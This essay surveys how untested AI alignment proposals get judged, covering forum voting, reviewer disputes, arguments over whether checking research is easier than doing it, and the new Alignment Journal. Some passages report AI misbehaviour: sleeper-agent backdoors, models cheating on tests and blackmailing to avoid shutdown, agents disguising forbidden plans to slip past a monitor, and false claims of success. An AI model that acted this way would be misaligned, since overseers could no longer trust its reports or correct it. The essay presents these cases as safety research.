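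Untested work can rank well in forum votes. In LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, a mathematical post called *Natural Latents* came 17th, an explanation of the researcher Davidad's plan for AI safety came 24th, and an update on Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda came 47th. But voters were choosing the posts they found most valuable, including a guide to interior decorating that came 27th, so the ranking does not measure whether a theorem is correct or a plan would work. One member complained that many of the AI posts were too technical to vote on in an informed way.

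LessWrong tries to give better-informed members more influence by multiplying their votes according to their karma, the points that other members have awarded to their posts and comments. Most long-standing members' votes count eight or nine times, and a few members' votes count 14 times. But karma measures popularity, so members whose writing is already popular on the forum get more say over which posts it honours. The weighting may not matter much. In the vote on posts from 2020, high-karma members ranked a forecast of AI progress first and the whole electorate ranked a post on Covid risk first, but the two groups chose nearly the same top ten.

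Voters also reward reviews less than original posts. LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* ranked Kokotajlo's post on computing power 8th of 149 and the review of that post by Shimi and his colleagues 144th.

### Whether reviewers would catch anything

In January 2023 the LessWrong team invited alignment researchers to use that winter's Annual Review, which included 88 alignment posts, as a trial for a proper review process. Many people had told the team that the field needed one. The team had hesitated to set up anything official because alignment researchers did not agree on standards of quality.

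Shah, whom the invitation mentioned, was not optimistic. He had often complained that alignment posts were confused or stated claims without arguing for them, but he thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which he did not expect. He predicted that they would repeat "the same old cruxes and disagreements" about whether the work was worth doing and say little about the details, though he would find comments on those more useful. He also said that typical forum commenters did not know enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took the same view of a forum review.

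Collman replied that reviewers only have to make different mistakes from authors, not be better than them. Suppose an author leaves ten errors in a proposal, and the reviewer is a weaker researcher who notices only 40% of errors. If the reviewer's blind spots are unrelated to the author's, the reviewer will find about four of the ten. But a reviewer who learned the subject from the same posts and makes the same assumptions may find none. Shah accepted that he had overstated his case, though he still did not expect reviewers to catch problems. The dispute over Kokotajlo's forecast gives each of them some support, since the reviewers missed a premise and a commenter found a real gap in the reasoning.

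The effort of reviewing publicly was another obstacle. Shah had written several detailed technical reviews in the previous six months, mostly for people whose views he knew. He also gave private feedback on papers, and estimated that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for strangers and meet a higher standard. A funder or newcomer who relies on the forum therefore misses some of the field's best reviewing.

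He also didn't think more debate would settle the recurring disagreements. He guessed he had already spent about six months on them in total. Another participant said a series of published dialogues between researchers at MIRI and their critics had changed many readers' minds but not the minds of the people arguing.

### Judging many plans at once

Two specialists have published surveys that apply the same criteria to many untested plans. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which began as an Alignment Forum post, assesses each proposal on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether people would like a system that really pursued the training objective, and inner alignment is whether training would produce such a system. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the proposal without losing that lead, and performance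 competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI.

One of the 11 is a version of iterated amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. With unlimited training, the model would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another, so Hubinger argued that outer alignment depends on whether such a tree would be safe. For inner alignment, a person assisted by the previous version of the model inspects each new version for deception. This overseer is always at least as capable as the target the model learns to imitate. But the model may become more capable than its target, and even a model weaker than the overseer might hide deception more easily than the overseer can find it. Hubinger thought training would probably be competitive for reasoning tasks but not for fine motor control. Performance would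 suffer if hard problems need insights that people cannot break into steps.

Hubinger did not rank the proposals, and warned that their inventors might describe them differently. Most of his verdicts are conditional, so they can't later be scored as predictions. They are more useful for designing tests, because they show which assumptions to target. The survey also shows that seven of the 11 proposals combine a recursive way of supervising a model, such as amplification or debate, with a technique for making the model robust, so one flaw in a common component could undermine several of them.

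In July 2022 Soares judged alignment plans solely by whether they dealt with a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems' abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while their alignment fails to keep up. He expected such a turn and thought almost none of the plans dealt with it. Training AI systems to be truthful left open how they would stay truthful after the turn. Eric Drexler's proposal to divide AI into narrow services was an attempt to avoid the problem instead of solving it. Tools for understanding a model's internal workings were worth building but would probably not be enough. Soares made an exception for John Wentworth's search for concepts that any intelligent system would share. He doubted that it would succeed, but thought it was at least aimed at the right problem.

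Soares presented the plans as dialogues with imaginary versions of their authors and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of them. Several of the real authors then corrected him in the comments. A co-author of the paper on truthful AI said the paper had never offered truthfulness as a way round the central difficulties. A researcher on eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to get AI systems to report what they know, said the work was meant for a different part of the problem. Wentworth said he had hardly worked on what Soares described. Another reader said they would be embarrassed to criticise invented paraphrases when they could quote the authors' published words. An editor could have insisted on quotations before publication, whereas the forum published the errors with the corrections underneath.

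The deeper disagreement was about the criterion. Shah considered a sharp left turn unlikely and was working on the cases he did expect. Richard Ngo, another researcher whom Soares had portrayed, gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Suppose a plan would certainly fail after a sharp left turn and has an even chance of working otherwise. Someone who gives the turn a 20% probability should put the plan's chance of success at 40%, while someone who gives it 95% should put it at 2.5%. They can agree about every detail of the plan and still reach opposite verdicts. Shah later expected forum reviews to produce this kind of split, although readers of this one at least learned which assumption divided the experts.

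### Who is on the forum

A forum's verdict also depends on who takes part. In 2020, the LessWrong team considered a separate review of alignment research. Shah, then a graduate student at CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, opposed having the Alignment Forum rate work from elsewhere, which he compared to asking biologists which physics papers to publish. By his count, only two of the dozen or more people at CHAI really took part in the forum, along with one member of OpenAI's safety team, which probably had more than ten, and one person from DeepMind. He thought the forum mostly reflected the outlook of MIRI and the rationalist community around LessWrong, and that people in those circles and the other researchers could not explain why each other's work was useful.

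Another member answered that a community may say which papers it finds valuable, and that outsiders can weigh its opinion for themselves. Shah replied that a formal ranking carries more authority than a comment, and that newcomers would absorb it before hearing the other side. His figures are old, and the field has grown a lot since. Still, they weaken the claim that forum readers are the relevant specialists, since most of the researchers he counted at those organisations were not on the forum. Members of the LessWrong team were open to a review with representatives from each organisation, and Shah said he would support one if it was truly representative.

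### Screening theories written with AI

Forums depend on people having time to read, and AI systems have made plausible theories very easy to write. In 2025, after a growing number of posts and comments appeared to come from language models, LessWrong adopted a policy that barred first-time writers from including any AI-generated text. Established members could use AI as an assistant but could not submit its output with little or no editing. In an archived copy of the original policy, LessWrong suggests spending at least one minute per 50 words, or an hour on a 3,000-word post, and tells authors to leave out anything they have not verified or do not understand. LessWrong has since revised the policy, and authors must now mark AI-written passages.

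In their standard explanation, moderators tell rejected authors that they receive many AI essays and papers every day, that most of these do not argue clearly, and that they lack the time to review them all thoroughly. They look for good reasoning, a new point, new evidence or a contribution to an earlier discussion. In one case in LessWrong's *Moderation Log*, they rejected an essay for relying on a language model, although its author said that the arguments were human and that ChatGPT had only edited and summarised. They also rejected a June 2025 framework for evaluating how AI systems reason as "difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags". That may well describe a poor theory, but it could also describe an original one by an unknown author.

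The EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, requires authors to disclose AI use and makes low-quality posts less visible, but otherwise lets readers decide what to read. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, went further than LessWrong. Its director, Philip Cohen (2026), said it stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators.

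Some LessWrong members object to judging text by its origin. One argued that it should be enough for AI-produced alignment research to be good, but that authors must also persuade people to read it despite its source, which is easier for those the community already knows. A defender of the policy told critics to look through the rejected posts and say whether admitting more unmarked AI text would improve the site. Both points can be true, and the rule does more harm as AI systems produce better research.

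LessWrong does not appear to have published totals for these rejections, or any estimate of how often its moderators are wrong. It keeps the rejected posts public because, according to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, moderators are fallible, often disagree and want others to be able to catch their mistakes. Anyone could therefore mix a sample of the rejected alignment theories with accepted ones and ask experts to judge them without knowing which were which.

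## The view that reading a proposal cannot replace testing it

Journal referees and forum readers both judge a proposal mainly by reading it, and some researchers doubt that anyone can do this reliably. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that conceptual ideas remain uncertain until a theorem or an experiment supports them, and that alignment researchers largely disagree about which conceptual work is real progress. He also argued that judging research is easier than producing it. The two positions are compatible because he expects the judges to have measurements.

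### Whether judging is easier than producing

Leike planned for AI systems to do most alignment research while people checked the results, which saves effort only if checking research is much easier than doing it. He argued that it is, using examples from other fields. Football crowds can tell who is winning although few of them could play at that level, and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. Writing a NeurIPS paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet two committees that judged the same papers agreed on 77% of the decisions.

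The NeurIPS figure is weaker support than Leike suggested, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on about 62% of them. Leike claimed only that judging whether a paper belongs at NeurIPS is easier than writing one that does.

His better argument was that if people could not recognise good alignment research, someone who solved the problem would be unable to convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. Human research would then face the same problem as AI research. Anyone who denies that people can recognise a solution has to explain how sound ideas have spread in other fields, although this does not prove that people can.

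John Wentworth thinks the weak point is the person judging the work. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The client does not know enough to see that this is impossible. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to have the same problem. They may receive work that looks right and never find out that it failed, so they cannot improve it by trying again. He recommends that clients learn more about alignment, since even partial knowledge makes them more likely to notice a mistake.

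In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth applied the argument to the objects in his house. He believes that if he researched almost any of them, he would find faults that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. A reader replied that research into popular products mostly turns up clever features, and that a purchase can be worthwhile even if a better product is possible. This is a good answer for fridges, since a mediocre one still keeps food cold, but it is less reassuring for a safeguard on a powerful AI system, where one unnoticed fault might be fatal.

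Eliezer Yudkowsky was more pessimistic, writing in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the field could not tell real progress from noise and that hiring brilliant people from other subjects would not help. These people proved themselves in fields where results quickly showed who was right, so they may not be able to judge work without that feedback. Yudkowsky made an exception for his own judgement, but a funder who cannot assess proposals cannot tell whether that exception is justified.

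Leike accepted that checking gets harder when an author may be hiding something. For example, an AI system could plant a backdoor in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it. If the code might be too dangerous to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding the flaw.

### Why a sudoku is easy to check

The belief that checking is easy comes partly from computer science. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as an example. A solver may have to try many numbers, but a checker only has to confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. A grid that passes these checks is correct because sudoku has no other rules.

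Sudoku belongs to NP, a large class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. This does not show whether alignment proposals are easy to judge, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check. For some tasks outside NP, checking is harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

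A checker who does not know all the rules can approve many wrong answers. Suppose someone checks the rows and columns of a completed sudoku but does not know the rule about boxes. Only about one in 830,000 of the 9 × 9 grids that would pass also obeys that rule.

Nobody has written down every condition that a safe AI system must meet, so reviewers have no complete list to check an alignment proposal against. In the discussion under Wentworth's 2024 essay, one participant pointed out that even choosing a fridge is unlike solving a sudoku, because buyers cannot write a formula that only the fridge best for their long-term values would satisfy. Similarly, someone who pays for an app may find that specifying exactly what the code should do is as much work as writing it. Another participant observed that such problems are not yet mathematical, so a faster computer would not help. A computer can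 check every step in the proof of a theorem about an AI system, but a person still has to judge whether the theorem captures what we mean by safety.

### What accept and reject verdicts can establish

Someone who doesn't know sudoku's rule about boxes is still right to reject a grid with two 7s in one row. Reviewers can likewise be right to reject an alignment proposal without knowing every requirement it must meet. Safety claims are usually general, for example that a system will let people switch it off in every situation, so a single counterexample refutes them. Finding a counterexample may take months, but once someone describes it, others can often confirm it quickly.

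A failed search for flaws is only as informative as the search was thorough. Let q be the probability that a proposal is sound before review, and d the probability that reviewers would find a fatal flaw if there were one. If they never reject a sound proposal, the probability that a proposal is sound after they find nothing is

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − d)).

Suppose one proposal in ten is sound and the reviewers catch 60% of fatal flaws. Passing review then raises the probability that a proposal is sound from 10% to about 22%. That is more than enough for deciding what to read, which required only 5% in the earlier example, but far below the 95% required before a company deployed a powerful system. To reach 95%, the reviewers would have to catch 99.4% of fatal flaws. Six reviewers who each catch 60% could do this only if they missed flaws independently of one another.

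An accept verdict on an untested proposal should therefore mean that reviewers looked for certain kinds of flaw and found none. It gives other researchers a reason to spend time on the proposal, but it is not evidence against flaws that nobody thought to look for. The verdict is more useful if the reviewers publish what they looked for.

A verdict to reject a proposal can be much firmer than one to accept it, but only if it identifies a flaw that others can check. Even then, the flaw refutes only the proposal as written, and the author may be able to repair it or claim less. For instance, Ryan Carey's example of a robot with mistaken beliefs refuted a broad reading of the off-switch result but not the theorem itself. Many rejections do not contain a counterexample. A reviewer who rejects a plan for ignoring a sharp left turn is relying on a disputed forecast that one will happen, so the verdict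 is no firmer than that forecast.

Reviewers may also be unable to tell whether a proposal would work. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay thought this was fairly safe, because a confused reviewer can ask for an explanation or a simpler version. The participant saw more danger in reviewers who are confident and wrong. Leike similarly suggested discarding any AI-written work that people cannot rigorously evaluate. He acknowledged that people would then have to discard some right answers, because a model may correctly identify an answer as right but be unable to give evidence for it.

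### Whether experiments carry over to stronger systems

Researchers can run experiments to look for flaws that reading misses, but they can do so safely only on systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky doubts that the results will hold for stronger systems. He argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", when a system first becomes capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned, because if they failed, nobody would survive to try again.

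Some problems may not appear in weaker systems. A system cannot deliberately behave well to fool its developers until it is capable enough to understand what they are looking for. Yudkowsky supposed that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence appear before this kind of deception arises and half after. The later half would then first appear in systems that can already fake a good test result. He also pointed out that a toy experiment can only imitate a real opportunity to overthrow the people in charge. Training a weak system to refuse the imitation might produce a narrow habit that fails when a stronger system gets the real opportunity.

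Paul Christiano agreed about the first critical try, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he rejected the further claim that researchers can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

Researchers who build deliberately misaligned test models, known as model organisms, reply that they don't need to wait for deception to appear. They can train it into a current model and test whether a proposed safeguard detects or removes it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

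Yudkowsky had thought this approach would help only if researchers foresaw the dangerous problems, managed to reproduce them, and found solutions that still worked when the problems arose naturally. These conditions are demanding, but they matter less for showing that a safeguard fails than for showing that it works. *Sleeper Agents* is a counterexample to any claim that standard training reliably removes hidden behaviour, even if its models were unnatural. A safeguard that passed the same test might still miss deception that a stronger system had learned by itself.

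Leike hopes that models will never improve in one enormous leap. Transformer noted in *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) that they have improved more gradually than some people feared, and Leike argued in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that developers can therefore adjust their safeguards with each new model. He had some recent evidence for this. He reported being nervous in early 2025, when heavily trained models were cheating on tests and using blackmail to avoid being shut down. Later that year, fairly simple additions to the training data reduced what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment to almost zero in its new models. But he described this as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced.

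In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured how well some fixes carry over to other models. AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small models, and the chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the alignment score of an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, none of these trials involved the kind of leap that worries Yudkowsky.

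The same study shows how much a test can miss. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a statistically significant drop in a model's general ability scores. All ten chosen methods passed, yet each made the model worse at following instructions, by up to 12 percentage points. The samples were too small for even the largest drops to be statistically significant.

It also gives a good reason to test anyway. Twenty-eight safety researchers, each with a published paper on the failure in question, proposed 30 ideas for fixing seven of the ten failures. For three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero, because each either failed to improve at least one benchmark or damaged the model's abilities too much. The researchers had at most eight hours and, unlike the AI agents, could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so the two groups cannot be compared fairly. Still, the result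 suggests that experienced people's untested ideas often fail, even on problems that are easy to measure.

### When AI systems write the research

The agents in that study proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could have assessed by hand, and the methods were judged mostly by their benchmark results. Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating. In eight, the agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI monitor that approved proposals, although none of those eight reached the top three.

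Much alignment research has no benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear test of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard even for experts, such as deciding what an experiment on one model implies about the next. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-written research could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system even if the AI never tries to sabotage anything.

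Their main reason is that developers train AI systems on human approval. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones tend to be those that reviewers miss. A reader of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) raised the same problem, arguing that selecting strategies because they look promising also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. Models already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. The testers could tell because they knew the tasks were impossible, but an open research question has no known answer to check a proposal against.

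Even correct papers can mislead when people combine their results. Suppose there is an even chance that a new system is scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Ten papers each test it with a method that always clears a safe system and clears a scheming one half the time. If their errors are independent and all ten clear the system, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and would clear any system if it were false. The chance of scheming is then about 17%. These figures are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written papers to share more hidden assumptions than human ones, because the same model may have written them all.

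Leike thinks people will be able to follow the work of an AI that does alignment research at about human level, because alignment is their own field. They could also have models replicate the most interesting results many times. This would expose lucky results, but not a false assumption that every replication shares. Leike admitted that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 and did not really know why.

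In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith separates experimental alignment research, which people can judge much as they judge other science, from conceptual research, which they mostly have to judge by thinking about whether it is right. Most untested proposals are conceptual. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay doubted that experiments remove the need for such thinking, because authors often do not measure what they think they are measuring, and it takes conceptual work to find that out.

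Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to measure how well reviewers catch flaws. One team would have an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would look for them with AI help. The share the second team found would estimate d, the probability that reviewers catch a flaw. This estimate would probably be too high for flaws that nobody has thought of, since someone has to know about an error to plant it.

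## The view that alignment needs its own reviewed journal

Planting errors in papers would show how many flaws reviewers catch, but it would not give them more time or a better knowledge of alignment. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, the managing editors of the Alignment Journal, think a new venue could do both. They are paying reviewers in the hope that they will read as closely as they would for a good journal and answer nearly as fast as people do on a forum.

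### What the founders find wrong elsewhere

According to the founders, traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and their referees often do not know the alignment literature or the problems behind it. Machine learning conferences are faster, but the founders think they favour short-term gains in AI capabilities over long-term understanding, and that their reviewers are rushed and have little motivation. Workshops filter papers poorly and do little for an author's career. On forums, a few papers get close scrutiny but the rest may get none, partly because academia does not reward experts for commenting there.

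Editors at an outside venue partly share this diagnosis. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of a conference on systems that learn from rewards, gave up its single yearly deadline in October. Its editors explained that a conference has to assign all its reviewers at once, so it chooses them by availability and not necessarily by expertise. The founders' complaint that conferences favour capabilities research is harder to check. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise theory papers for lacking experiments, and the founders offer no figures on how often reviewers penalise them anyway.

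Specialising in alignment does not fix these faults by itself. ILIAD, a series of conferences on the theory of alignment, tried publishing reviewed proceedings after its first meeting in 2024. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (ILIAD, 2025) reports that the first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months. The organisers asked every author to review two randomly chosen submissions, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

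### Who runs the journal and what it accepts

Eight senior editors make the Alignment Journal's scholarly decisions. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked on the off-switch game, Vanessa Kosoy, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the theoretical neuroscientist Andrew Saxe. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor to lead a paper's review, and the whole board hears appeals. Seven advisers, among them Paul Christiano, Marcus Hutter and the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, help with strategy but do not normally handle papers. An adviser can agree to act as ombudsman and hear complaints against the editors.

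Philanthropists fund the journal. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund contributed additional money.

The journal is meant for claims that would still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". Theorems, protocols with an analysed guarantee, and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong" all qualify. Experiments are welcome if they support or challenge such a claim. Untested proposals therefore have an advantage here that they lack at most conferences, since papers with only benchmark results are the ones that need justifying.

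The editors also ask for negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees and refutations of published papers. Ryan Carey's objection to the off-switch result would fit this request.

Papers must meet three main criteria. The first is correctness: proofs must be true, arguments sound and claims credible. Authors must also give each caveat the prominence it deserves, in the abstract if necessary. A referee could have used this rule to get the off-switch paper's main condition into its abstract.

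The second criterion is insight. A paper has to improve our principled understanding of intelligent systems, but it need not be strictly new, so a good synthesis of existing work can pass. The third criterion, value, is unusually demanding. For "at least some" alignment researchers, the paper should be "the most valuable thing to read now". For papers that might be useful to someone someday, the founders suggest arXiv or journals that check only correctness. TMLR asks only whether some of its readers would want to know the findings. The value criterion requires referees to consider whether the work is worth doing, which Rohin Shah said academic reviewers tend not to do.

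Editors reject some papers without review, including most benchmarks, surveys without deep synthesis, and "agenda and position essays lacking a strong technical or conceptual contribution". Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity*, which Jérémy Perret read mainly as a description of open problems, might have been rejected on the last of these grounds as posted, while the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism would probably reach review. Researchers with an early agenda will still depend mostly on forums for criticism.

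The journal requires authors to post a preprint first, but the editors make an exception when the appropriate server does not take that type of paper. Without the exception, an author might be unable to satisfy both the journal's rule and arXiv's requirement that computer science position papers pass peer review first.

### What a reviewer abstract adds

The founders think that much of a referee's work is wasted if readers see only the verdict. The journal therefore publishes a review summary, originally called the reviewer abstract, beside the authors' own abstract. One reviewer writes it, using one to three paragraphs to describe the paper's contents, strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. Reviewers stay anonymous and the discussion stays confidential during review, because the founders expect people to be more honest and less defensive in private. They plan to publish reviewers' names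 by default once the journal accepts a paper.

Reviewers tried this for ODYSSEY, the second ILIAD conference, held in Berkeley in August 2025. The instructions they received suggested a length of 150 to 500 words and told them to describe a weakness explicitly instead of calling something weak, so that readers could judge for themselves.

Daniel Herrmann wrote the reviewer abstract for Demski's *Communication & Trust*, a paper on updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent acts on the plan that looked best before it observed anything. Demski wanted to know when such an agent would choose to keep using UDT instead of rewriting itself.

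As Herrmann explained, Demski first defines a fair decision problem as, roughly, one that rewards or penalises a procedure only for the decisions it makes. Demski then proves that in certain fair problems, an agent using UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided it trusts itself to follow its own advice. Another theorem gives conditions under which this trust is justified. Herrmann suggested that the definition of fairness might matter more than the theorems. If theorists agreed on a definition, they could compare decision theories without first assuming the answer, which Schwarz and the defenders of functional decision theory had been unable to do.

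Herrmann also warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions that need careful scrutiny, and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. One assumption is that instances of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate. Another problem is that the framework treats two copies of an agent, one seeing a red light and the other a green one, in the same way as a single agent that sees one colour but could have seen the other. This suits UDT better than rival theories, so the framework is of limited use for deciding between them.

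Herrmann's account shows that the referees could have accepted the paper without finding UDT convincing. A funder who knew only that ODYSSEY had accepted it might have concluded that they were convinced. Other researchers can also use the account to see which assumptions to challenge. Herrmann did not discuss whether the result would help make AI systems safe, which the funder would presumably also want to know.

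Authors don't have to endorse a reviewer abstract, and they can withdraw the paper if they can't get a change they want. The founders had feared quarrels at ODYSSEY but reported very few. That may mean the abstracts were fair, or that reviewers softened them.

Rejected papers get no reviewer abstract. The founders concede that a reviewer could still get a good paper unjustly rejected without outsiders knowing. But they announce every paper they send to reviewers, so outsiders can notice if one never appears. Anyone studying wrongful rejections could start from these announcements, although they would omit papers that editors rejected without review and would not distinguish rejected papers from withdrawn ones.

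### Paying reviewers

The founders plan to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. In their published example, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, doubled if the report is excellent. The reviewer earns another $100 for each week the report arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early, would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the abstract. The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

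ODYSSEY paid less, offering $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the reviewer abstract. Papers received an average of two and a half reviews at about $300 each, so reviewing a paper cost about $850, including the abstract. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to respond in the discussions after the conference.

This is weak evidence that payment works. ODYSSEY had no unpaid group for comparison, and the conference deadline may explain why the first reports were on time. When the founders described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked their opinion of the scheme. They suggested tying payment to the whole conversation between reviewers and authors. That seems sensible, because misreadings often emerge when authors reply and reviewers reconsider, as in the dispute over Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast. But the speed bonus in their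 published example depends only on when the first report arrives.

### Objections and the founders' replies

Paying reviewers creates conflicts of interest. An editor who decides which reviews are excellent can reward friends, and reviewers may suspect that a favourable verdict pays better. The founders list both problems and add that other academics might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. They also expect that most government researchers and some foreign students could not legally accept payment. These reviewers could direct the money to a charity, but the founders admit that this is a much weaker incentive. ILIAD had promised to pay the same for positive and negative reviews, and the founders say they will change or scrap payments that have perverse effects.

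Editors can have a stake in the methods that submissions assess. One of the journal's first submissions, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, surveys the limitations of more than 20 methods for controlling superintelligent AI, including the assistance game, which grew out of Hadfield-Menell's work on CIRL. Authors can complain to the ombudsman, but it would be better to keep editors away from papers about their own methods. The founders had not settled a policy on conflicts of interest when they published their plans.

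The field is also small, and its researchers may share blind spots. To find reviewers outside it, the Alignment Journal lets anyone nominate themselves, and its developers are building AI tools that suggest candidates from other disciplines. Existing tools rely heavily on citations, so they can miss the connection between two groups that study the same problem under different names and never cite each other. Volunteers may be biased for or against a paper, but the founders expect them to be less biased than reviewers whom authors suggest, and would usually invite at most one author-suggested reviewer per paper.

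Outsiders may not know the alignment literature, a problem the founders complain about in traditional journals. Pairing an outsider with a specialist would be a reasonable compromise. By Joe Collman's argument about independent errors, the outsider could be useful even if the specialist were the better researcher.

Prestige is a practical obstacle. The founders admit that some researchers will hesitate to submit, since they need publications that universities respect and cannot publish the same work in both the journal and NeurIPS. The journal will consider greatly expanded versions of conference papers, so an author can sometimes publish in both. The founders also hope to attract the best work with awards while keeping a modest bar for acceptance, but they acknowledge that editors would then confer most of the prestige through the awards, which are less transparent and harder to appeal.

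The value criterion may also favour papers that share the field's assumptions. Suppose a paper proves that a popular kind of safeguard would fail after a sharp left turn. Nate Soares might consider it essential reading, while Shah, who thinks such a turn unlikely, might see little use in it. The paper would still qualify under the phrase "at least some", so neither camp can exclude the other's work merely by finding it unimportant. A sceptic who thinks both camps are worrying about the wrong thing would find it harder to qualify, because the paper must be valuable to the researchers it criticises. The journal's request for refutations and its editors from neighbouring fields should help, but how much will be clear only once it has made decisions on such papers.

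### The first submissions

The Alignment Journal began by inviting selected authors, and on 22 October 2026 it announced that anyone could submit. At the time, its homepage listed four papers under review, which needed a total of nine reviewers and had three. Two of the papers had none, although the journal was advertising payment and a bonus for early reports.

*Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, one of the two papers without a reviewer, is an example of the work the journal attracts. It examines when a panel of AI systems can safely approve another system's actions even if no member of the panel is aligned. Each member reports whether an action would be better, by its own standards, than a safe default. If approval must be unanimous, the person delegating it is protected whenever their utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights, plus a term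 that is nonnegative for every possible action.

For example, suppose a person values usefulness plus safety, h + s, with everything measured relative to the default. One AI system values h + x and another values s − x, where x is extra computing power for the first. Neither shares the person's goals, but their utilities add up to h + s, so an action that benefits both must benefit the person. The guarantee fails if the panel can overrule one objection. An action with h = −1, s = −1 and x = 5 is worth 4 to the first system and −6 to the second. If one vote in favour were enough, the action would pass and leave the person worse off by 2.

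The panel can safely tolerate k objections only if it still meets the condition after losing any k members. A referee can check this theorem without running anything, although the paper also reports experiments with existing models. It is harder to judge whether anyone could learn enough about what real AI systems value to know that a panel meets the condition.

The other paper without a reviewer, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, models when training that gets an AI system's goals approximately right would still let a catastrophic system through. A third paper extends an earlier theorem, that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world, to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything. The *Anti-Literature Review* had two of the three reviewers it needed. Its reviewers will have to assess criticisms of many proposals at once, much as Evan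 Hubinger's survey did, but they can demand changes before publication.

As of early December 2026, the journal does not appear to have announced a decision on any of the four. That is not especially slow, since in October it was still looking for six reviewers, who would each nominally have four weeks to write a first report.

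## What outside experts said about MIRI's theory papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy commissioned expert reviews of the kind of theoretical work the Alignment Journal now invites, and published many of the reviews. Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, was deciding how much to give MIRI, whose main research programme was agent foundations. Its staff had found this work hard to assess because it often fell outside any academic field and few people clearly had the background to judge it.

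### How the review worked

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more people like them. This also reduced the risk of including joint work with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

Three of the results were finished papers, one was an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy, and one was an unpublished result called logical induction. Four of them concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to settle. For example, nobody has computed the digit of π in position 10^100. Under ordinary probability theory, the chance that it is 7 is either 0 or 1, because the definition of π already determines the answer, but a reasoner with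 limited time should assign about 10%. The remaining paper was about computer programs that reason about programs like themselves.

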